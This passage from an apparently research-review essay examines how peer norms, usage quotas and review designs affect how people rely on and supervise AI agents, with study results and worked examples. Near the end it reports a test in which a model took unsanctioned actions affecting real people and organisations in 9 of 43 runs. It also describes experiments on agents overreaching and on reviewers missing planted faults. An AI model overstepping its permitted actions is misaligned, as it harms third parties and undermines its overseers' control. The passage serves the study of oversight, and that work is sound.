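| Newcomer used AI | 4.32 | 3.90 |
| Newcomer asked the senior analyst | 3.19 | 3.25 |

After adjusting for age, sex and education, Kornowicz and colleagues found that going against the norm raised regret by 0.25 points and using AI raised it by 0.89. When other people used AI, the extra regret from using it was about 0.52 points smaller, but it didn't disappear. In Bogard and Shu's results, by contrast, an algorithm-friendly norm reversed the aversion to algorithms. Kornowicz and colleagues suggest that the regret scale or the lower stakes might explain the difference. Their participants may also have reasonably thought that a senior analyst would give better advice on a market report.

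The norm affected regret almost only among newcomers who used AI. Asking the senior analyst while everyone else used AI added about 0.06 points of regret, which was indistinguishable from zero. An AI-friendly office therefore seems to make using AI feel safer without making people feel bad about refusing it.

It made no significant difference whether the norm came from colleagues or the boss, though Microsoft's engineers were more likely to try a coding agent if their own manager used it. Kornowicz and colleagues suspect that the boss and the colleagues may have seemed too alike in the story. The boss also merely set an example, without telling the newcomer to use AI or threatening consequences.

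The study measured imagined regret about AI advice, not delegation to an agent. Participants made no choices, and the report in the story always failed. Someone who keeps supervising an agent may worry mainly about being slow, which the story doesn't cover.

### Who takes the blame?

In their written explanations, participants put less blame on technology than on people, which may be one reason why using AI led to more regret. A newcomer who follows a senior analyst's bad advice can share responsibility with the analyst, but sharing it with a chatbot is harder. Participants who had asked the analyst in an office that used AI were especially likely to blame the analyst.

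If this holds for agents, developers might supervise them more closely than they would a colleague, because they expect to answer alone for the agent's mistakes. But Kornowicz and colleagues also cite work suggesting that decision-makers delegate to algorithms to avoid blame. Which happens probably depends on whether the boss accepts "the agent did it" as an excuse.

How much other people blame someone for a mistake also depends on what is usual. *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) reports two studies with 1,199 people in total. In the first, participants read about a college that tested either an admissions officer or an algorithm on old applications. Whichever was tested failed to spot 16 of 30 students who had never graduated. Participants also read that one of the two was the conventional method, used by the college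 for ten years and by 85% of the field. They then rated how serious and worrying the mistakes were, from 1 to 6.

Participants rated the algorithm's mistakes 0.78 points worse than the human officer's identical mistakes when officers were the convention, but only 0.31 points worse when algorithms were. The gap narrowed mostly because ratings of the officer became harsher, rising from 4.23 to 4.60, while ratings of the algorithm fell only from 5.01 to 4.91. If people judge coding the same way, making agents standard may do little to excuse an agent's mistakes and more to make developers who work by hand look bad when they make mistakes.

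### Failing in company

It can be rational to follow others purely to protect a reputation. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) models managers who care what employers will think of their ability. Under some conditions, these managers copy other managers' investments and ignore substantial private evidence, which is bad for society.

In an invented example, two managers decide in turn whether to adopt an agent, and each is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled. Skilled managers all see the same evidence about the agent, and that evidence is right 80% of the time. Each unskilled manager sees evidence no better than a coin toss. Their employer later learns whether the agent was good, and judges the managers on the assumption that each followed their own evidence.

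| How the second manager's decision turned out | Employer's estimate that the second manager is skilled |
|---|---|
| Right, and the same as the first manager's | 65% |
| Right, but different from the first manager's | 53% |
| Wrong, but the same as the first manager's | 46% |
| Wrong, and different from the first manager's | 13% |

A shared failure does little damage because skilled managers make the same mistakes as each other. A manager who fails alone looks unskilled.

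Suppose the first manager adopts the agent, but the second manager's evidence is against it. The two pieces of evidence cancel out, so the agent is equally likely to be good or bad. On average, the employer will estimate the second manager's skill at 56% if that manager also adopts the agent, but at only 33% if they reject it. An employer who realises that the second manager would have copied the first regardless learns nothing from the adoption and keeps the estimate at 50%, which is still better for the manager than 33%.

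Even if the second manager had much stronger evidence, unknown to the employer, that cut the chance that the agent is good to 15%, adopting the agent would still be slightly better for the manager's reputation. The manager would then be copying a choice that they were fairly sure was wrong, unlike someone in an information cascade, who believes that the crowd is probably right.

Except in special cases, herding of this kind doesn't require skilled managers to see related evidence, as Ottaviani and Sørensen show in a comment on Scharfstein and Stein's model. Scharfstein and Stein had thought it did. In the example, if skilled managers' evidence were independent, the employer's estimate of the chance that the second manager is skilled would average 45% if that manager rejected the agent. It would stay at 50% if the manager copied the first, as long as the employer expected copying.

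The same reasoning could apply to supervision. If an agent deletes a database, a team lead who dropped code review after every other team had done so can say that skipping review was normal practice. Where review is still the norm, this reasoning may also keep a team reviewing code long after the evidence shows that it no longer needs to.

### Companies that copy each other

Whole organisations can also imitate each other. In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organisations in the same field become so alike. One answer they gave was that organisations facing uncertainty copy others that seem successful or legitimate. They are most likely to do this when they understand a technology poorly or have unclear goals. Consultants and staff who change jobs carry practices from one organisation to the next. This copying can make organisations more alike without making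 them more efficient.

AI agents fit this description well. A company that can't measure what agents contribute can at least tell its investors that it uses them as much as its rivals do. But rivals may also adopt agents at the same time because they have all just heard of the same new model. Influence is therefore even harder to show between companies than between engineers at Microsoft.

Competition can also weaken oversight when firms don't imitate each other. In another invented example, two firms compete for a contract worth 10. If both supervise their agents, or neither does, each has an even chance of winning, worth 5 on average. If only one stops supervising, it works faster and wins. A firm that stops also expects to lose 3 from accidents. Each firm therefore gains 2 by stopping, whatever the other does, but if both stop, each expects to make 2 instead of the 5 it would expect if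 both supervised.

| | Other firm supervises | Other firm stops |
|---|---|---|
| This firm supervises | 5 | 0 |
| This firm stops | 7 | 2 |

Each firm gains by stopping supervision, whatever the other does, so both stop and end up with 2 instead of 5. This happens even if both know exactly how often the agent fails, so better information would not change it. Both would keep supervising if the expected losses from accidents were above 5, for instance because the law made firms pay for more of the harm.

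### Targets, reviews and leaderboards

Some employers explicitly demand that staff use AI. Meta's head of human resources told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a focus of their 2026 performance reviews, according to *当Token成为绩效，员工被赶进新赛马场* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) that draws partly on American reporting. An employee then built a leaderboard of more than 85,000 colleagues' use of tokens, the small chunks of text that AI models read and write. It listed the 250 heaviest users and gave the leaders titles such as "Token Legend". The top user used about 281 billion tokens in 30 days, roughly 400 times the average. The leaderboard closed two days after it became public.

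*26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers* (Ortutay and Olson, 2026) reports a lawsuit alleging that Meta used token-usage dashboards, among other data, to decide whom to lay off. The employees say this penalised people on medical or parental leave, who couldn't add to their token totals. Meta says that the claims have no merit and that people, not AI, made the decisions. Whatever the court decides, employees who hear about such a case may conclude that low AI use puts their jobs at risk.

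Employers have also begun to discourage AI use for its own sake. Amazon shut down an internal AI leaderboard because of "tokenmaxxing", or running up usage to look good (Tilo, 2026, *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*). Employees had been giving the AI pointless tasks to climb the ranking, according to Huxiu. In revised guidance, Amazon tells engineers to embrace AI but also recognise when it doesn't help (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*). Some Microsoft employees were spending $10,000 to $28,000 a month on tokens, and the company now wants AI use to lead to meaningful results, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft cracks down on employee AI use*.

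These stories show that some people game usage figures, but not how many. Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) had the data to measure this in *When Less Is More*, their study of a Chinese medical-device company that gave about 5,000 employees an AI assistant in March 2025. The assistant was a chatbot, not an agent, and answered questions about products, customers and regulations. Only 14.8% of employees tried it in the first month. The company then required everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month. Employees who missed the target were warned the first time and later fined about 2% of their monthly pay.

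By the end of June, 59.1% had used the assistant at least once. But many seemed to be filling a quota. In a given month, 12% of users submitted exactly 200 queries, and only 5% submitted more than 220. Daily use more than doubled as the end of the month approached. Gong and colleagues had the text of every query and found that 31% either repeated an earlier query exactly or had nothing to do with work.

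In July, after complaints that the target took too much time, headquarters lowered it to 100. Some branches switched at once, while 15 kept enforcing the old target until December, so Gong and colleagues could compare the two groups. The lower target cut use by about 29 queries per employee per month, 26 of which were repeated or off-task. Monthly sales rose by 7% among some 500 sales employees, but they came from only eight branches, and the data can't show exactly why they sold more.

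Mandates like this one make popularity even less informative. A new employee who saw that most colleagues used the assistant every month would have seen mainly the effect of the company's fines for not using it.

### Does pressure to use agents reduce checking?

Almost all of this evidence concerns pressure to use an agent rather than pressure to stop checking it. Bogard and Shu's participants chose between forecasters, and Kornowicz and colleagues' participants imagined taking advice. Gong and colleagues counted queries and sales. None of these figures shows whether a norm or a target changed how carefully people read the AI's output.

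A usage target may not lead people to rely on AI. An employee can meet a quota by typing the same question fifty times, without delegating any work or needing to trust or check the answers.

Usage targets could weaken oversight by drawing engineers' time away from reading what agents produce. An engineer whose performance review depends on token count has a reason to start another agent task instead of reading the changes from the last one, because reading them adds no tokens. But having a second agent check the first does use tokens, so the engineer might also do more automated checking.

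The closest evidence is Wu and colleagues' survey of developers. It found a link between demanding supervision and pressure to keep up, but that link doesn't show that anyone checked less.

Norms about checking could also work differently from norms about use. In a team where everyone reads the agent's changes, a developer who stops and then loses data has made the unusual choice, and will probably regret it more and get more of the blame. That should help to keep people checking, but the protection disappears once most of the team has stopped. If Kornowicz and colleagues' results carry over, a newcomer who kept checking would then feel little regret about being different, so the norm wouldn't force anyone to stop. But a newcomer who did stop would feel less exposed to regret and blame than in a team where everyone checks, and so would have one less reason to be careful.

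Fear of blame may also lead people to approve an agent's actions without checking them. Someone who must approve each action can click through the prompts and later say that they followed the procedure. Unlike someone who leaves the checks to a colleague, this person may not expect anybody to do them.

### Can these pressures do good?

People often avoid tools that would help them, as many did in the share-price experiment, and pressure from others can overcome this reluctance. Bogard and Shu see norms as a way to get people to use algorithms that outperform human judgement. Where too few employees use AI, Kornowicz and colleagues suggest telling the reluctant ones that its use is common. A company with a good tool and hundreds of reluctant employees could reasonably want to push them to use it.

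The medical-device company's mandate partly supports this argument. When the company had only offered the assistant, about one employee in seven tried it, and many of the others would probably not have learned what it could do without some pressure.

But a norm can push people towards a bad tool as easily as towards a good one. In the baseball experiment, the stated norm moved people's bets even though the scout's and the algorithm's forecasts were identical. So the value of this pressure depends on whether the people who set the norm have good evidence about the tool, and a manager who is copying other companies may not have that evidence.

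Too much pressure can also be wasteful. When the medical-device company halved its target, original, work-related queries fell by less than three per employee per month, a change small enough to be due to chance. The higher target had produced a lot more activity but hardly any more useful work.

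## Which changes to supervision help people judge agents better?

Developers may check an agent's work badly even when they have time to check it and no reason to fear looking slow. Researchers have tried to help by changing what people see, when they see it and what they must do before accepting the AI's output. Most of their experiments used AI systems that only give advice, but a few from 2026 used agents.

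### How to tell whether a change works

A change to supervision works if people become more accurate at accepting good work and rejecting bad work. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls this appropriate reliance, and distinguishes it from over-reliance, which is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance, which is rejecting correct advice. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), many studies record only how often people switch to the AI's answer or how far they move towards it. Neither measure shows whether people were right to change their answers.

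In an invented example, an agent proposes 100 changes to a team's code, of which 50 are good and 50 are faulty.

| | Faulty changes accepted | Good changes rejected | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Developers trust the agent less | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Developers judge its work better | 20 | 10 | 30 |

The last two rows would look equally good in an experiment that counted only the faulty changes developers accepted. But in the middle row, developers have only become more suspicious of every change, and they reject a good change for each faulty one they stop.

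General suspicion is more wasteful when the agent is usually right. If only 10 of the 100 changes were faulty, the same drop in acceptance would stop 2 more faulty changes and reject 18 more good ones. That would still be worthwhile if accepting a faulty change did more than nine times as much damage as rejecting a good one.

Real experiments show a similar trade-off. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), about 400 people answered hard logic questions, read advice from a language model and could then change their answers. The figures below cover cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice.

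| Form of the advice | Adopted correct advice | Adopted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| With a reminder to verify it | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| An argument that left out the final answer | 58% | 37% |

Highlighting made people less likely to adopt wrong advice. It may also have made them less likely to adopt correct advice, though that drop could be chance. Only the reminder reliably improved the ratio of correct to wrong adoptions, and the improvement didn't carry over to a second task, guessing the number of beans in a jar.

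### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Some designs make people think before they can rely on the AI. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three such designs with 199 people, who looked at photos of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and reasons immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, click to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

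When the AI was wrong, people using these three designs followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw its suggestion immediately. They found the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for the other group. People without any AI found it in 49% of the same meals, so the extra thinking recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's wrong suggestions.

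The two groups did almost equally well over all the meals, at 57% and 56%. Since the AI was wrong on only a quarter of the meals, these figures imply that people who had to stop and think did roughly five percentage points worse when the AI was right. The three designs didn't differ significantly, so deciding first may be no better than pausing.

Later work confirms that deciding first isn't enough to keep people from following wrong advice. Every participant in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* answered before seeing the advice, and those who got plain advice still adopted more than half of the wrong answers that conflicted with their own.

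Making a decision before seeing the AI's answer is also harder with an agent, because a developer who had already written the code would hardly need the agent. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people write down their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, which also gives auditors a record. For a coding task, that might mean noting which files should change and which cases the code must handle.

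### Adjusting help to the user's trust

People who distrust an AI need different help from people who trust it too much. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, gave laypeople science questions and doctors descriptions of simulated patients. For each of 30 problems, participants decided alone, saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, decided again, learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

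The doctors' ratings of their trust in the AI predicted their mistakes. They accepted 26% of its misdiagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% when it was higher.

Srinivasan and Thomason had the AI argue for its answer when users' trust was low and against it when trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance, which includes both over-reliance and under-reliance, by up to 38% and improved decision accuracy by up to 20%. These are the best results from several versions of the experiment, with only 20 to 30 people in each group. Forced pauses reduced over-reliance but not under-reliance.

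The method would be hard to use with agents. Participants learned the correct answer after every problem, while a developer may never find out that a change was faulty. The AI also relied on people to report their trust, because Srinivasan and Thomason couldn't infer it accurately from behaviour. Asking developers to rate their trust after every action would give them another prompt to click through.

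### Showing confidence, reasons and track records

An agent's track record seems to help when people can connect it to the current task. In the experiments described earlier, people relied on AI more sensibly when they knew its accuracy and could assess their own skill, or when they saw the correct answer after each conversation.

The evidence for showing the AI's confidence in each answer is weaker. In the meal experiment, adding a confidence figure when the AI was uncertain made no significant difference compared with showing its reasons alone.

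An AI's explanations can persuade people without helping them spot its errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Written explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but people still rejected only about 40% of wrong advice. They made more correct decisions with explanations because they followed the AI more often, and it was usually right.

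Some participants also saw two verdicts behind the AI's answer, one based on photos of the car and one on its specifications. When the verdicts agreed, seeing them raised acceptance of correct advice from 70.8% to 80.0%, but cut rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. Seeing the verdicts conflict didn't change people's decisions. Agreement was no reason to trust the AI more, since it was right equally often when the verdicts conflicted. Both verdicts also came from the same model, so they weren't independent.

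*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports a similar reaction to agreement among teams in a question-answering contest. Teams were more likely to miss useful AI help (3.9% of opportunities) than to give up a correct answer because of the AI (1.7%), but when two AIs agreed on a wrong answer, teams gave up correct answers more than 10% of the time. A developer might likewise trust an agent's code more when a second AI approves it, even if both run on the same model and tend to miss the same errors.

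### Planting faults to keep reviewers alert

Airports insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of luggage, partly to keep screeners alert. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an agent's output in the same way. If a reviewer missed one, the employer could order a break, a change of task or more training. They haven't tested the idea, and they warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that an employer could reuse the results in performance reviews.

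The closest test with an agent is a coding experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026). Thirty-six people each completed six Python tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied tests in two, and had a silent fault that the tests didn't catch in the other two. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions.

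Participants found and fixed the silent fault in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5.

A visible failure may have made people more careful for a short time. They caught 12 of 24 silent faults (50%) that came straight after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. The 50% is only slightly higher than the 39% they caught before the visible failure, and the difference could be chance. The published counts are also slightly inconsistent, because the overall catch rate after a visible failure implies 14 catches, but these two groups total 13. One more catch would double the lower rate to 18%.

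Feedback looks more promising. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. They caught 10 of 36 silent faults before the feedback and 18 of 35 afterwards, while their confidence barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09. But everyone got the feedback, so the improvement may just reflect practice. A planted-fault programme would give people the same kind of feedback on what they had missed.

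If reviewers missed a planted fault, somebody would have to remove it before the code reached customers. Reviewers might also become good at spotting only planted faults if these appeared in one of every twenty changes and real ones in one of every thousand.

### Asking for fewer, weightier approvals

Since Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single requests, it seems sensible to ask for their approval less often and on larger pieces of work. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting the agent act freely within set limits, finish a logical unit of work, and then present all the changes together. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes research on identifying which of a coding agent's decisions most need human review.

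*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) offers a partial test. In its experiment, 113 people who did not work in software supervised a simulated agent through 18 everyday actions. Seven of those actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

| | Person approves every action | AI decides when to ask | Person writes rules in advance |
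|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average permission prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

The AI allowed eight harmless actions by itself and referred the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, to the person. Seven of the ten prompts therefore deserved a refusal, compared with seven of eighteen when people had to review every action. Having fewer prompts saved people effort, but they didn't refuse the unrequested actions any more often.

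People who wrote their own rules mostly put off the decision. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that came up. Writing the rules may have made them feel they had already dealt with the danger.

The experiment may underestimate the benefit of prompting people less often. Participants spent only about two minutes supervising, so they had little time to get tired of prompts. They may also have welcomed some of the unrequested actions, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Yan also assigned the last recruits only to the group that wrote rules, so the groups weren't fully random.

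### Reviewing the agent's plan

People may accept an agent's plan just because it reads well. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether questions about a plan make people more critical. The 214 participants reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a deliberate error. One group had to identify the plan's assumptions, and another had to consider what would happen if a step changed. A third group did both, and a fourth got no extra questions.

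Over-reliance was lowest among people who looked for assumptions and highest among those who considered changed steps. Only the difference between these two groups was reliable, so the experiment doesn't show that questions about assumptions work better than no questions. Participants nevertheless found the questions about changed steps more helpful, so a team that chose its review questions based on what developers liked might pick the wrong ones.

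Developers also take shortcuts when they review finished code. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. To save time, some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Developers who relied on that shortcut would have missed every silent fault in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues.

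### Auditing, monitoring and steering in a laboratory

Passi and Singh saw ways to check an agent in the fruit-fly laboratory that took less effort than reading everything it did. They divide oversight into steering before the work, monitoring during it and auditing afterwards. The researchers needed an audit to find the one-fly shortcut, but monitoring could be much quicker.

One task was to work out when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs over time. A walking fly moves these legs alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls. If they rise together, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. The check takes seconds and doesn't depend on the agent's account of its own work. But it would miss an error that shifted every label by one video frame, because the lines would still alternate.

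Steering led to an argument over how much to tell the agent in advance. With a short prompt, the agent had to choose more of the method itself, so its wrong assumptions were easier to see. A detailed prompt could "smuggle a solution", as the project's supervisor put it, which made the agent's success weak evidence of its own ability. This also matters for social proof, because a colleague may get good results from careful instructions that a newcomer never sees, and the same agent may do worse with the newcomer's one-line request.

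Passi and Singh recommend that makers of agents let users click on any part of a result to see the steps that produced it. They also want employers to decide who can stop an agent, revoke its access or order a rerun, and to give those people time to do this. These are sensible conclusions from fieldwork, but Passi and Singh didn't test whether the changes help people catch more faults.

### Widening autonomy in stages

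A team could also let an agent do low-stakes work unsupervised first, and give it more freedom only after measurements show that it succeeds. None of the experiments described here tested this, but the earlier calculations suggest that the team could stop supervising small jobs long before large ones. It would need to see about 1,500 tasks without a failure if a failure wastes 1,000 minutes, but only about 150 if a failure wastes 100 minutes.

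It would have to keep separate records for each kind of work and continue checking some of the unsupervised work. Suppose an agent fails on 2% of tasks, and a reviewer checks a random tenth of the tasks and catches half the failures in that sample. The reviewer would find the first failure after 1,000 tasks on average, compared with 100 if they checked every task. A clean record during that time would be weak evidence for moving to the next stage.

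Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the task without AI so that their skills don't fade. The coding experiment suggests that skill matters, since advanced Python programmers fixed 57% of silent faults and beginners only 17%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. But the experiment included only seven advanced programmers and six beginners, and it didn't test whether practice preserves skill.

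### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes some of these aims a legal duty. It covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as some that screen job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can watch for anomalies, interpret the output, and override or stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically or too much. Acting autonomously doesn't in itself make an agent high-risk, so many coding agents probably fall outside the article.

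Under the original Act, these duties would begin on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to no later than December 2027 for uses on the Act's high-risk list and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Being aware of over-reliance doesn't necessarily prevent it. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* tested a simple way to raise awareness, a reminder to verify advice. The reminder worked for logic questions but not for estimating the number of beans in a jar.

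### Do any of these changes counter peer influence?

None of the experiments in this section varied what participants knew about other users, so they can't show whether any of these changes would stop a developer from copying colleagues. Mishra and colleagues came closest, but the agreement they showed people was between two outputs of one AI. They suggest herding as one possible reason why this agreement was so persuasive, but acknowledge they can't confirm it.

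Arguing against the AI's answer when trust is high might still help, whether that trust came from experience or from colleagues' example. It would do nothing for a developer who already doubts the agent but has stopped checking it to keep up with the team.

The best-tested remedy for a social cause of poor checking is to have people expect feedback on their own performance. In the simulated control room, people checked less because a partner was also checking, but when they expected individual feedback, they checked about as much as people working alone. A team that plants faults could privately tell each reviewer what they missed, instead of reporting one score for the whole team.

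## What information about other users would help instead of mislead?

A newcomer to a team can see that six colleagues use an agent, but not how often it has failed them, how many people gave up on it, or who tested it before hearing what the others thought. Employers, vendors and governments could supply some of these facts. The case for doing so rests mostly on theory and experiments with simpler tools, because hardly anyone has tried it with AI agents.

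### Counting failures instead of users

A user count can be the same whether an agent works well or badly. Suppose 50 teams use an agent and each logs its results on 30 comparable tasks. As in the supervision example, a good agent fails on 0.1% of tasks and a bad one on 2%.

| Average result | Good agent | Bad agent |
|---|---|---|
| Teams using it | 50 | 50 |
| Teams that see no failure in their 30 tasks | 48.5 | 27.3 |
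| Failures in all 1,500 tasks | 1.5 | 30 |

A single team can't reliably tell the two agents apart, because 27 of the 50 teams with the bad agent have seen no failures. If those 27 recommend it and the other 23 say nothing, a newcomer will hear only honest success stories about an agent that needs supervision. The teams' pooled log, with about 30 failures, would put the failure rate between 1.4% and 2.8%. At ten tasks a day each, the teams would collect this evidence in three days, while one developer would need the 150 working days calculated earlier.

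A list of failures misleads readers unless it includes the number of tasks. Even the good agent has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 1,500 tasks, so a list without that number would make nearly every agent look dangerous.

The log should also record how closely people checked the work. Suppose two agents both fail on 2% of tasks, but users notice half of one agent's failures and only a tenth of the other's. Their logs will show failure rates of 1% and 0.2%, so the agent with the less careful users will look five times as reliable.

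An average failure rate can also hide which teams are at risk. If the agent never fails for 45 teams but fails on 20% of tasks for five teams with an unusual database, the overall rate is 2%, even though no team has that rate. Listing failures by type of task and set-up would warn the teams at risk.

### Does showing accuracy help people choose?

*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people make better choices among AI systems when they can see how accurate each one is. The 330 participants looked for signs of cancer in pictures of skin, decided on loan applications and tried to spot fake hotel reviews, with ten rounds of each task. In every round they could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and poor ones 15%. Each correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about ten cents.

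Three, six or nine of the ten systems were poor, depending on the group. Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others also saw an accuracy score, which was high for every good system but also for a third of the poor ones. The poor systems with high scores imitated products that do well in benchmarks but badly in real use. Another 30 people, who faced nine poor systems, also saw a rating of the data behind each system, and this rating was enough to identify the good one.

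The percentages in the table follow from this design, and the last column gives the measured effect of showing the accuracy score.

| Poor systems | Chance that a randomly chosen system is right | Chance that a system with a high score is right | Extra coins per ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 67.5% | 80.6% | 36.4 |
| 6 of 10 | 45.0% | 65.0% | 23.8 |
| 9 of 10 | 22.5% | 33.8% | 8.0 (could be chance) |

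The researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own. With six poor systems, delegating was therefore worse than answering alone unless the system had a high score. With nine, it was worse even if the score was high.

So partial disclosure helped, unless nearly all the systems were poor. The extra coins amount to about one more correct answer in ten rounds. With the score, people delegated about as often as without it, but they chose better systems. Those who saw only names learned little from 30 rounds of feedback. They overestimated the number of poor systems when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine.

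Full information helped more, adding 91.4 coins per ten rounds, but people underused it. Although they could identify a system that was right 90% of the time, they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions and lost almost a fifth of what they could have earned. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust as possible reasons.

The participants knew nothing about each other's choices, so the experiment can't show whether an accuracy score would outweigh a user count. They also learned after every round whether the answer was right, but users of an AI agent often don't find out.

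### Testing before hearing from others

An honest log of outcomes takes time to build, and until it exists, newcomers will keep learning from each other's choices. Those choices reveal more if some people make them without seeing what anyone else did. Bikhchandani and colleagues call such people "sacrificial lambs" because they give up the benefit of copying. *Optimizing Information in the Herd* (Sgroi, 2002) calls them guinea pigs and studies what happens when a planner or a firm makes a first group decide early.

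The cascade example shows how much it can help to have some developers decide separately first. Suppose 100 developers each have a test that is right 70% of the time. If they decide one after another, each seeing the earlier choices, an average of 16 will choose wrongly. If the first ten decide separately and the other 90 then see all ten choices, the average falls to about nine. The chance that the crowd settles on the wrong answer drops from 15.5% to 6.3%. Among the first ten, however, the average number who choose wrongly rises from two to three.

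A team could do something similar before a meeting about a new agent. Each member would try the agent on their own work and write down a verdict, and the team lead would reveal all the verdicts at once. This wouldn't help much if everyone ran the same tests, because they would all miss the same faults.

### Paying for outside tests

Outside testers can spare teams from repeating each other's work. If supervising a task takes one minute, 50 teams that each ran their own trial of 1,500 tasks would spend 1,250 hours in total. One shared trial would take 25 hours, or half an hour per team. But each team would rather let the others pay for it, as in the volunteer's dilemma, so an industry group or a government may have to fund it.

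A published test can also make later choices worse. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain that if the first public test is only slightly more accurate than people's private ones, everyone will follow it and their choices will add no new information. If private tests are right 70% of the time and the public one 71%, the crowd would be wrong 29% of the time, nearly twice as often as without the public test. The public test would have to be right more than 84.5% of the time to improve on an ordinary cascade. A funder should therefore pay for one very accurate test, or pay for several separate tests and publish their results together.

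The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has published an outside test that gives the number of both failures and attempts. It asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is 21%, though with so few runs the true rate could be from about 11% to 35%. The result is also a poor guide to ordinary office work, because the testers had deliberately given the model internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards.

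### Who tested it, and who left?

Recommendations would mislead less if they came with the number of independent tests behind them. Suppose seven colleagues recommend an agent. If each adopted it because it passed their own test, and each test is 70% accurate, the chance that the agent is reliable is 99.7%. If two tested it and the other five copied them, the chance is 84.5%. A newcomer could judge which figure is closer from a note such as "two of the seven tested this version on our code."

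The experiment by Grebe and colleagues showed that people are unlikely to work this out for themselves. Bikhchandani and colleagues add that counting copied opinions as separate evidence gives well-connected people too much influence. A newcomer may hear about one admired engineer's test from five coworkers and count it five times. Talking to those coworkers might not help, because people often leave out the reasons for their choices, especially reasons they got from someone else.

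User counts also leave out everyone who decided against the product. Bikhchandani and colleagues give the example that Tesla sales are easy to look up, but nobody knows how many people considered buying a Tesla and didn't. They describe a model in which people see only the number of adopters and don't know how many others have decided. A large group then almost always ends up adopting, whether or not the product is good.

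An add-on store could show how many people removed an add-on within a month, and why. These reports may be unusually informative, since someone who rejects a popular product may well have strong evidence against it. Some will have removed it for reasons unrelated to reliability, such as price, so the store would have to ask each person why.

### Correcting beliefs about colleagues

A newcomer may overestimate how much colleagues trust an agent. Six developers who have turned off permission prompts look equally relaxed, but four of them may read every change before it goes live. If the agent makes a faulty change in 2% of tasks and these four catch half of the faults, faulty changes go live in only 1% of their tasks. For a newcomer who also turned off the prompts but didn't read the changes, the figure would be 2%.

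A team lead could correct this with an anonymous poll on which changes people read, which mode they use, and whether they chose that mode or kept the default.

The poll could backfire if it revealed that most of the team had stopped checking, because the newcomer would then be right to think that not checking was normal. Publishing the agent's failure rate alongside the answers would reduce this risk, as would asking people how much checking they think the team should do. If most want more checking than they think their colleagues want, telling them so might make it easier for them to start checking again. No study appears to have tested such a poll among users of AI agents.

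### Do incident reports change what people do?

Published quality information has changed people's choices in other markets. Erlei and colleagues cite research showing that prominent hygiene grades improved restaurant kitchens and drew customers to the better restaurants. Ratings of health insurance plans changed which plans people joined.

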